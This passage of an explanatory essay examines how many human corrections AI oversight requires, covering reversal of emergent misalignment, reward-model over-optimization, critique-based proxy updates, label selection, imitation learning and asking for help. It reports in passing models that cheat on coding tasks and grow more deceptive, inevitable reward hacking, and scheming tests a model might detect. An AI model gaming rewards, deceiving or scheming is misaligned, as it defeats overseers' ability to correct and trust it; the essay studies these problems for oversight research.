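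In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They could bring misaligned models close to their original behaviour by adjusting single features. Bad training also weakens some features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of these re-aligns the models too.

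The form of the examples also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions and answers about villains and domination reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on web documents with the same content did not. If good examples work the same way, an overseer should write the answers the model should give instead of essays about good conduct.

There are reasons not to expect such small numbers in general. On a broader set of tests, every type of misaligned behaviour decreased, but some types were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated examples removed the general malice better than they removed the specific bad habit. The 44 questions can also miss problems. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on them even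 though it had become more deceptive.

The researchers had also just caused the problem themselves, so they knew what to correct. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, so the experiment measured how few good examples a model needs, but not how much human work it takes to identify them. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

### Why a proxy stops working

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a model to write better short stories than any it has written before, because the overseer can't get them by reactivating an old behaviour. The model writes many stories, receives a grade for each and becomes more likely to write stories like the best ones. This can take more than 100,000 grades, so developers use a proxy reward model, which imitates an expert's judgement, to do most of the grading.

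The proxy is reliable only on outputs similar to those it learned from, and training changes the model's outputs. Eventually the model produces more of something that the proxy overrates. The proxy's score keeps rising while the expert's rating falls, which is called over-optimization.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. The average true reward starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.67 under moderate optimization, and falls to 0.40 under stronger optimization. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it.

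The proxy's own score does not reveal a loss of general ability. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some small models trained against a weak reward model beat their earlier versions in more than 90% of comparisons judged by that same reward model, but their accuracy on standard tests of general ability fell by more than ten percentage points.

### Correcting the proxy as the model changes

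Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, deal with over-optimization by repeatedly correcting the proxy:

1. Train the model against the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's judgement of the outputs starts to fall.
3. Have the expert write critiques of the model's latest outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then return to step 1.

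As in DAgger, the expert's corrections cover situations that the learner has got itself into.

Ye and Benton tested the method on two tasks that have no objectively right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. The proxy was initially the same model as the one being trained. The expert was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored it from 0 to 100.

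To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measure every other method by the share of this improvement it achieves, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (score after training − score before) / (score after direct expert training − score before)

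A method that recovers 35% of the gap for stories therefore raises the score by about 14 points. In the table, "fewer" means fewer expert samples than direct expert training uses, and one sample is one graded output.

| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training against the unmodified proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the task instructions, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Proxy with an improved grading prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
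| Fine-tuned proxy, small data sets | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, largest data set | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The improved grading prompt usually contained a rubric, which the expert model wrote after comparing its own grades for ten outputs with the proxy's. For stories, nearly all the improvement came before the second update. For plans, the rubrics added nothing to the 39% that the unmodified proxy had already recovered. The corrections therefore did not produce the "30 times fewer" reduction.

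Putting the expert's graded examples straight into the prompt mostly didn't work. It did also recover about 35% when each story topic had its own examples, using around 5,000 expert samples, but it didn't help with the plans.

Fine-tuning the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better, but not with only a few examples. For stories, a small number of samples made the proxy agree less with the expert than before, and it needed thousands to improve. LIMA's 1,000 examples are therefore a poor guide to how many it takes to teach a model an expert's taste.

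### Critiques, scores and fresh outputs

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the largest setting. Over-optimization set in within 200 training steps after every update. Proxies trained with critiques were robust enough to be updated only every 500 or 800 steps. Proxies that learned only from the critiques recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as those that also received the scores.

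An expert who is short of time should therefore probably keep the explanation and drop the score. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the scores-only proxy produced just a number, while the others wrote an assessment first. Some of the other proxies' robustness may come from this extra reasoning.

Collecting critiques of new outputs also helped. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original story model with proxies from different rounds. The second and third proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. The later two had also learned from more critiques in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the newer stories.

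All these results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and no person gave any feedback. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of four to five points, but it could write thousands of long critiques without the fatigue a person would feel. Human experts might disagree with one another, or write shorter critiques from which a proxy learns less.

### Where the expert's time goes

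Ye and Benton give no itemised account of the expert samples, but their settings are detailed enough to reconstruct one round of the rubric method for stories. Writing a rubric takes ten samples. To choose among 20 candidate rubrics, they compare the proxy's grades with the expert's on 800 stories, 16 for each of 50 topics. During training, the expert grades 100 stories every 50 steps to detect over-optimization. If the round lasts 350 steps, as in one of their comparisons, the budget is:

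| Purpose | Expert samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubric | 10 | 1% |
| Comparing candidate rubrics | 800 | 53% |
| Detecting over-optimization | 7 × 100 = 700 | 46% |
| Total | 1,510 | 100% |

The first row assumes that all the candidates come from the same ten stories. If each of the 20 candidates used a different ten, writing them would take 200 samples, or 12% of a larger total. In both cases, nearly all the expert's work goes into evaluating the proxy. Ye and Benton likewise report using most of their budget to compare proxies and detect over-optimization.

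The run used about 3,000 samples over four rounds, half of what four separate rounds of this size would need. This is partly because the method stores every graded story for reuse, so a story graded to detect over-optimization can later help compare rubrics. The rounds may also have been shorter.

Comparing 20 rubrics takes no more expert samples than comparing two, because all the candidates grade the same 800 stories. The comparison ignores whether the proxy is too generous overall. If the expert gives two stories on the same topic 40 and 60 and the proxy gives them 80 and 90, both would push the model towards the second story. Ye and Benton therefore correlate the two graders' advantages, meaning how far each grader places a story above or below the average for its topic. With some simplifications, the improvement from a small training step is proportional to:

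average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)

A positive correlation should thus mean that training helps. In practice, the estimates mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because faults such as incoherence or excessive length can ruin the outputs suddenly. The regular checks are therefore hard to give up, especially since Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse.

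Fine-tuning divides the samples differently. Ye and Benton updated the fine-tuned proxies at fixed intervals, so all the samples went into training the proxy. The smallest setting for stories used 3,000 samples at the start and 1,500 for each update, or 7,500 after three updates. The largest used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 for each update, or 50,000 in total. Three updates are consistent with the published ratios. If 3,000 samples are 50 times fewer than direct training used, direct training used about 150,000, which is 20 times 7,500 and three times 50,000.

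Closing the whole gap therefore took almost seven times as many samples as closing 80% of it. If a human expert needed ten minutes per critique, 7,500 critiques would take 1,250 hours, and 50,000 would take more than 8,000 hours. These totals don't include checks during training, and someone would still need to make some because training became unstable in the smaller settings and Ye and Benton had to cut it short.

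### Choosing at random is hard to beat

Because critiques are this expensive, an overseer would like to choose the most useful outputs to criticise. Ye and Benton tried two ways of choosing examples for grading prompts, each from a pool of about 100 outputs. The first was to choose outputs that the proxy graded very differently across ten attempts, and the second was to choose those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most.

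Neither selection method produced a proxy that agreed with the expert more than one made from randomly chosen examples, either at the start or after training had changed the model. Two prompts made from the same examples differed more from each other than the selection methods' averages did. Writing several rubrics and keeping the best therefore seems more useful than searching for the best examples. Choosing examples by disagreement also wouldn't have saved the expert any work, because the expert had to grade the whole pool first.

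This is evidence against selecting examples for a prompt, which has room for only five or ten. Ye and Benton judged the selection methods by how well the proxy agreed with the expert, and didn't train a model against each proxy. They also didn't test selection for fine-tuning, where the proxy learns from thousands of examples.

Oh and colleagues tested selection in training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They selected the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then pairs of answers that it rated very differently. With four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this method had no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

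The selection method did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Gemma-2B learned to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes made its general abilities collapse, with average losses of 10 and 12 percentage points under two reward models. With the selection method, those abilities hardly changed. In a different task, labelling hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four selection strategies and found none that reliably beat random sampling.

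### When selection seems to help

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest advantages from selecting which labels a person checks. A language model first labels all the pairs of answers in a data set, and a reward model is trained on these labels. If the reward model's scores contradict a label or barely support it, the label is likely to be wrong, so a person checks some of those pairs. The next reward model is trained on the AI labels that look most reliable and on the person's labels, which are repeated four times in the training data. The process then repeats.

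Labels from GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 74.7% of the time on a data set of 161,000 pairs of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The RLTHF reward model reached 89.6% after humans labelled 6% of the pairs, about 9,700. On 93,000 pairs of summaries, human labels for 7% raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. The improvement per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on the first data set and 5.3 times as large on the second.

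Xu and colleagues then trained small language models on the resulting labels. The table shows how often another language model rated a trained model's answers above those the same model gave before this training.

| Source of the labels | Helpful and harmless answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
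| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs humans label can't explain all of this. If 25.3% of the AI labels are wrong, human labels for a random 6% of pairs would raise agreement by about 1.5 percentage points. Even if every human label replaced a wrong one, agreement would rise only to 80.7%. The rest of the gain has to come from how the reward model generalises from the corrections and how RLTHF filters its data.

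Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments confirms this. They started from a weaker model's labels and turned off the repetition of human labels and the filtering of doubtful AI labels. After five rounds of targeted human labelling, agreement on the first data set was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.7% with no human labels. The random baseline added human labels to the AI ones without repetition or filtering, so a fairer test of selection would give randomly chosen labels both.

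The "human" labels were also unusually easy to learn. Xu and colleagues took them from existing data sets and reversed the labels that a reward model disagreed with, 25% in one set and 20% in the other. They did this to remove annotation errors, and training on the reversed labels did give better results. But it also made the labels more like a reward model's, which suits a method that uses a reward model to find mistakes.

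Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs from which the model should learn something new. For each pair they calculate g, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. A matrix V keeps track of the directions of the pairs chosen so far, and the method picks the pair with the highest value of:

√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

Suppose there are only two directions and V starts as the identity matrix. After four pairs of length 1 in the first direction, another such pair scores 1/√5 = 0.45, while a pair in the second direction scores 1. The method therefore selects a pair in the second direction next.

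In each round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 pairs and labelled 50. They compared ActiveDPO with random choice and two other selection methods, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarisation and question answering. They report that ActiveDPO consistently led to the highest average reward, but show the results only as graphs. The same reward model provided the labels and scored the results, on 100 prompts per task. Lin and colleagues also note that the methods differ less with larger models.

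ActiveDPO's advantage did not hold in a later test by another group. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, gave each method 1,800 labels to train three models on three data sets, each with several goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In eight of the nine cases, ActiveDPO's average reward was no higher than that of random choice, though many of the differences were within the noise. The test put ActiveDPO at some disadvantage because it wasn't designed for several goals.

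Vu and colleagues' method had the highest average reward in all nine cases, often by a small margin. It multiplies a novelty score like ActiveDPO's by |q − p|, where q is the model's probability of preferring the first answer and p is an estimate of the judge's probability of preferring it. If both are 0.9, a label would probably only confirm what the model already prefers, so the pair scores 0. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.2, the factor is 0.7. To score highly, a pair needs to be both new to the model and one the model probably gets wrong.

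The largest saving comes from a simulation without people or language models. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tried to recover the scores of 100 items from noisy comparisons. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, works like a chess tournament in which players meet opponents of similar strength. Like a learner that asks about its most uncertain cases, it prefers pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the first item wins. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard method with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

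### What may explain the conflict

The learner in that simulation only had to rank the 100 items it was comparing. Those items form 4,950 different pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover the average pair more than three times, and many of the pairs have an obvious winner. A language model has to learn from comparisons how to answer other questions. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos point out that a reward model also has to apply what it learns to every part of an answer, which their simulation leaves out.

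Oh and colleagues suspect that random choice does well because a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant, so almost any pair teaches it something. Selection can help more when most of the pool is redundant. In RLTHF, for example, about three quarters of randomly chosen human labels would only confirm a label that the AI had already got right.

A critique of a story describes the expert's standards rather than replacing a wrong label, and an expert can probably explain those standards just as well using an ordinary story as a disputed one. That would account for Ye and Benton's negative result even if selection does help with simple labels.

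Studies also disagree about which pairs to select. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality and matched or beat earlier selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with a small predicted difference were better. It also found that labels were more useful in earlier rounds. Both studies used automatic judges instead of people.

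The source of the answers may explain the difference. Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from 30 language models of very different ability, so a large predicted difference between two answers often means that one is much better and worth imitating. When both answers come from the model in training, a large difference may only mean that the model is already confident about which is better. Lin and colleagues make this argument about an earlier method that favoured large differences. It worked well at first, when the model's confident rankings were often wrong, but did badly in later rounds, when most were right and the labels corrected little.

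## Setting the budget as the task grows

The number of corrections a task needs depends heavily on how the task becomes more complex. A form with more fields may need no more corrections than a short one, but each unexplained exception to a policy needs at least one.

| What grows | Effect on the corrections needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conditions | One more example per condition | Theorem for conjunctions |
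| Irrelevant features | None, if a teacher picks the examples | Theorem for conjunctions |
| Unconnected exceptions | At least one example each | Theorem |
| Alternatives to the right rule | Between one more question per doubling and one per alternative | Theorem |
| Steps in a task | Between no more demonstrations and growth with the square of the number of steps | Theorems, with some measurements |
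| Time in operation, when errors are irreversible | Requests for help grow somewhat more slowly than time | Theorem, as an upper limit |
| Unrelated tasks | In proportion to their number in the worst case | Theorem; how much generalisation saves is a matter of measurement |
| Time needed to judge an output | Cost rises in proportion, and no number is enough if the judgements are unreliable | Measurement for the cost, argument for reliability |

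### Conditions, exceptions and near-alternatives

When a teacher chooses the examples, a conjunction such as the rule for expense claims needs more of them only as the number of relevant fields grows. Exceptions can require many more examples. Suppose the company also pays 12 employees without a receipt, and the form records nothing else that these 12 have in common. A rule that lists only 11 of them is wrong only on claims from the twelfth, so only an example from that person can rule it out. The same is true for each of the 12, so the exceptions take at least 12 examples. Showing that nobody else is an exception takes one more for every other employee, just as teaching a mail filter to block nobody took one for every sender. Adding a field for job title might help, because if the 12 are the company's drivers, a single condition can replace the list.

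When a task has more possible rules, the number of extra questions needed depends on how many rules each answer excludes. Going from 1,000 possible rules to a million adds only ten questions if every answer halves the rules that remain, but 999,000 if every answer excludes a single rule.

Random examples also take longer to rule out alternatives that are close to the target. Suppose two policies differ only for claims above €10,000, and one claim in 2,000 is that large. A teacher who knows about the difference can show such a claim immediately, but random sampling takes 2,000 claims on average to produce one.

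### Longer sequences of actions

A robot or software agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task, and each mistake can lead to others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, shows how quickly mistakes can add up when a learner only copies an expert's demonstrations.

Suppose that in the situations the expert encounters, the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t of a T-step task then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. The probability that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most:

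ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and colleagues give the limit as T²ε, which also covers learners that make most of their mistakes early. The number of mistakes can grow this fast in an example they cite, where a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training, the previous item is always correct, but afterwards the learner has to rely on its own last prediction. If the items are yes/no values, one mistake can make every later prediction wrong until another mistake reverses it. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is 4.7 in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000, compared with 0.1 and 1 if mistakes were independent.

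Growth is slower if the learner trains on the situations that it gets itself into. Let ε now be its error rate in those situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Compare a run in which the expert takes over after t steps with one in which the expert takes over after t + 1. The two differ only in who chooses one action, which costs at most u and only matters if the learner chooses wrongly. Adding up these differences over all T steps limits the learner's extra cost to:

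uTε

If a driver can steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is again T²ε.

Even when mistakes grow only linearly with the length of the task, the number of labels can grow faster. DAgger's guarantee requires on the order of uT rounds, even if each round provides unlimited data. The expert labels all T states of at least one run in every round, so the number of labels grows at least as fast as uT². With only a few runs per round, the basic version of the guarantee requires on the order of u²T² rounds, although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to lower this.

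Copying an expert is also often better than the T² limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. At each step, this loss penalises the learner by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action, rather than counting wrong actions. Over a whole demonstration, the penalties add up to −log of the probability that the learner would have chosen all the same actions, so the learner is fitting complete runs instead of isolated steps.

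This helps because learner and expert visit the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, so a learner that rarely departs from the expert's demonstrations will also rarely go wrong by itself. With n demonstrations, a class of |Π| possible policies and a total reward between 0 and R, the learner falls short of the expert by at most the following amount, with probability 1 − δ:

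8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

Suppose there are a million possible policies and a run earns one point if it succeeds. About 2,800 demonstrations then guarantee a success rate within five percentage points of the expert's, with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many steps the task has, although longer demonstrations take the expert more time.

This result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy class contains the expert's behaviour. The learner must also use largely the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task doesn't add more to learn. The table shows how many demonstrations are needed to keep the total shortfall constant as the number of steps T grows.

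| | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum reward for the run | Independent of T | Grows as T |
| Up to one point per step | Grows as T | Grows as T² |

When each step is worth one point, the maximum reward also grows with the number of steps, T. If the overseer only wants the learner to earn a fixed share of that maximum, the number of demonstrations needed by a learner with shared parameters again doesn't depend on T.

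Foster and colleagues also proved that in the shared case, correcting the learner in its own states can't improve on this growth in general, even if every mistake is easy to undo. In the bottom-right case, such corrections can reduce T² to uT. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall relative to the maximum reward, which supports the theory. Results for generating text were similar but less clear.

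Human demonstrators seldom meet these conditions. If an expert doesn't always choose the same action in the same situation, and each step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², even with shared parameters. If the expert reacts to something the robot can't see, the policy class doesn't contain the expert's behaviour. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may miss practical benefits of correcting a learner in the states it reaches itself. An overseer can check for these benefits by testing the learner on longer and longer tasks. If a learner trained on consistent demonstrations has a success rate that falls sharply as tasks get longer, takeovers will probably help more than further demonstrations.

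### When a mistake cannot be undone

Some mistakes are too serious to learn from. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent with two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trying them out is no use, so it has to ask someone.

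How often a learner has to ask for help depends on how much one answer reveals about other situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that runs for T steps and can ask a mentor what to do at any of them. They want the agent's total risk of an irreparable error to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. They proved that this is impossible in general. An agent that asks this rarely can be almost certain to make an irreparable error, even if the mentor never would.

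The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right answer. Suppose there are 100,000 equally common sections, and the agent asks about 10,000 of them during ten million steps. It has to guess in the other 90,000 and is wrong in half of them, so it takes about 4.5 million wrong actions. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 400,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

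The agent can do much better under two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the usual sense, for example because the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated. Second, advice for one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For example, a doctor's judgement of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

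The agent then mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm. It asks the mentor at some randomly chosen steps, and whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. CRSAIL, which requests labels only for unfamiliar states, works similarly but lacks this guarantee.

If n numbers describe a situation, the number of requests the 2024 paper's method needs grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Plaut and colleagues lowered this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in 2025. The table leaves out constant factors, so only the growth is meaningful.

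| Numbers describing a situation | Growth | Requests in 1 million steps | Requests in 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 178,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 681,000 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 4.8 million |

When each situation is described by ten numbers, the agent still asks the mentor on about half of the steps after ten million steps. More dimensions leave more room for situations unlike any the mentor has commented on. Asking this often is enough for the guarantee, but asking less may work in practice, especially if the agent keeps meeting the same kinds of situation.

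The 2025 paper also proves that such an agent can earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in an environment that never resets. Both results guarantee only that the agent matches the mentor, and both require the mentor to answer before the agent acts. A budget for this kind of oversight therefore has to cover someone being available all the time, even if the agent seldom asks for help.

### More tasks to agree on

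A system that does many unrelated jobs may need separate corrections for each. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M tasks. Each task has up to D possible situations and an objective that scores each situation between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, for every task, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ. They may start with different beliefs, but they reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact.

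Even under these ideal conditions, there are cases in which the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to:

M N² log(1/ε)

Ten times as many tasks need at least ten times as many bits, and twice as many agents need four times as many. The number of bits grows with the square of the number of agents because every pair of agents has to agree. If the agents only have to agree with one overseer, linear growth is more realistic.

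Nayebi proves a higher minimum number of messages for agents that change their minds gradually and first work out a shared set of starting beliefs. This minimum includes an extra term proportional to M N² D ν, where ν measures how far apart their beliefs were initially. Agents in the model can always reach agreement, using at most on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. This upper limit grows with the cube of the number of tasks, M, so there is a large gap between the number of messages proven necessary and the number proven sufficient.

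The lower limit is a worst case. It shows that some sets of M tasks are this hard, but not how common they are. The proof in the first version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), uses tasks that don't overlap and information that only some of the agents have. This setup rules out generalisation, because agreement on one task gives no information about the next.

Suppose a system has 1,000 tasks, each of which can be done in 16 styles. If the right style for one task is unrelated to the right style for any other, identifying all of them takes four yes/no answers per task, or 4,000 in total. If the same style is right everywhere and the system generalises it, four answers are enough. If 20 tasks are exceptions, the teacher gives four answers for the general style and four for each exception, 84 in total. But the teacher has to find the exceptions first, which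 may mean checking all 1,000 tasks.

Language models seem to fall between the extremes. In OpenAI's misalignment experiment, training on a little correct health advice nearly eliminated the model's broadly malicious behavior but was less effective at stopping it from writing insecure code. Correcting general tendencies may therefore require a budget that hardly grows with the number of tasks, while correcting specific habits may require one that does grow. This conjecture is based on few experiments, and an overseer would have to test it on the tasks in question.

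The number of corrections needed also depends on how many bits each one carries. Conveying 4,000 bits takes at least 4,000 comparisons, but a page or two of written instructions can contain as much information. The theorem limits how far the instructions can be compressed, but a model that has learned from human text may start with beliefs close enough to the overseer's that it needs much less information.

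Nayebi also concludes that some reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people want, is inevitable when there are many possible situations. For agents with limited computing power, the argument concerns rare situations. If two agents learn about each other by random sampling, and their beliefs differ only about something with probability ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover the difference. An overseer who already suspects where the danger lies can check those cases directly, so Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

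### Dividing labels between tasks

Splitting a budget equally among several tasks is often wasteful. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the classic solution in 1934, for surveys that sample different groups of people. It applies directly when an overseer wants to estimate how well a system does at each task.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the labels for a task, n the number of labels, c the cost of one label and w the importance of the task. The average of n independent labels has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The overseer therefore has to minimise the sum of wσ²/n over all tasks while keeping the sum of cn within the budget.

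One more label for a task reduces its weighted error by about wσ²/n², or wσ²/(cn²) per unit of cost. If this value is higher for one task than for another, moving some of the budget to the first task reduces the total error. At the best division the values are equal, so:

n ∝ σ√(w/c)

The weight w multiplies the squared error. If an overseer thinks of importance as a multiplier a on the error itself, then w = a² and the rule becomes n ∝ aσ/√c, or importance times spread, divided by the square root of cost.

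Suppose 500 labels have to cover two equally important tasks with spreads of 0.4 and 0.1, and every label costs the same. For pass/fail labels, these spreads correspond to failure rates of 20% and 1%. The first task should get four times as many labels, 400 against 100, which gives a total squared error of 0.16/400 + 0.01/100 = 0.0005. An equal split gives 0.00068, and would need 680 labels to do as well.

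If labels for the first task cost four times as much as labels for the second, the first task should get only twice as many. If a failure at the second task is dangerous, the overseer has to weight it more heavily, since 100 labels will contain only one failure on average.

The same derivation works for corrections a system learns from, as long as each task's error falls in proportion to 1/n. If the error is k/n, the best number of corrections is proportional to √(wk/c), so a task that is 16 times as hard to learn should get four times as many. This assumes that corrections for one task don't help with the others, which is often wrong for language models.

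The spreads are usually unknown at the start. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, estimate them while spending the budget. In their setting, an AI system makes predictions for every task, and human labels correct them. The division of the budget depends on the spread that remains in the human answers after the best use of the AI's predictions. If the AI predicts people's answers well, even a task whose answers vary widely needs few labels.

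After each label, the method updates its estimates and chooses the task in which another label would reduce the error most for its cost. It deliberately overestimates the spread of each task's labels so that it doesn't neglect a task whose first few labels happened to be similar.

In a simulation with 2,000 labels and large differences between tasks, the method's expected error was 3.4% above the lowest possible, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. In the synthetic experiments, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it needed at most 4.5% fewer labels.

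The survey questions differed less overall than the hardest and easiest ones suggest. The remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, a factor of ten, but because the rule uses the square root, the hardest question should get only about three times as many labels as the easiest. A rough calculation from the overall variation that Ye and colleagues report suggests that even knowing every question's spread in advance would save only about a tenth of the labels. When the researchers also made importance and cost vary strongly, the rule reduced error by up to 40% compared with an equal split. An overseer whose tasks are similar in variance, importance and cost therefore loses little by dividing the budget equally.

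### Outputs that are hard to judge

Longer outputs take longer to judge. A budget of 100 hours allows about 5,850 comparisons at the speed measured for short summaries, but only about 860 at the speed of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, who compared long answers.

Difficult outputs can also make judgements less reliable, which can affect the budget far more. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 judges if each is right 60% of the time, and about 6,800 if each is right 51% of the time. At 50%, adding judges doesn't help, and below 50%, each additional pair makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

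People with the same background also tend to make the same mistakes. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judgements is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 judges are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than five.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that both problems will affect AI systems that do safety research. They focus on tasks with no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. For such tasks, human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. Training on more approvals can make things worse, because the mistakes that survive are the ones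 reviewers are least likely to notice.

AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an AI doing research saves a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

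Correlated errors can mislead an overseer even when each piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, the probability would fall to 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, the papers would have reported the same results whether or not the system was scheming. The probability is then about 9%, and further papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

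Bowkis and colleagues present an argument and do not measure how common such errors are. If they are right, an overseer who faces these tasks should spend less on collecting more judgements of the same kind and more on improving the judgements or finding independent evidence. Breaking a question into smaller parts can help if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but someone still has to combine the answers and allow for shared errors. Another option is to train the system on related tasks that people can judge and hope that it generalises, but nobody can check directly whether it has without a reliable way to judge the difficult task.

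Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing possible solutions on tasks that specialists can judge and non-specialists can't. The specialists' answers then show whether a solution makes the non-specialists' judgements more accurate. The same test could help set the budget. If non-specialists do little better than chance even with help, a few hours of a specialist's time may be more useful than thousands of labels from non-specialists.

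## Checking whether the corrections were enough

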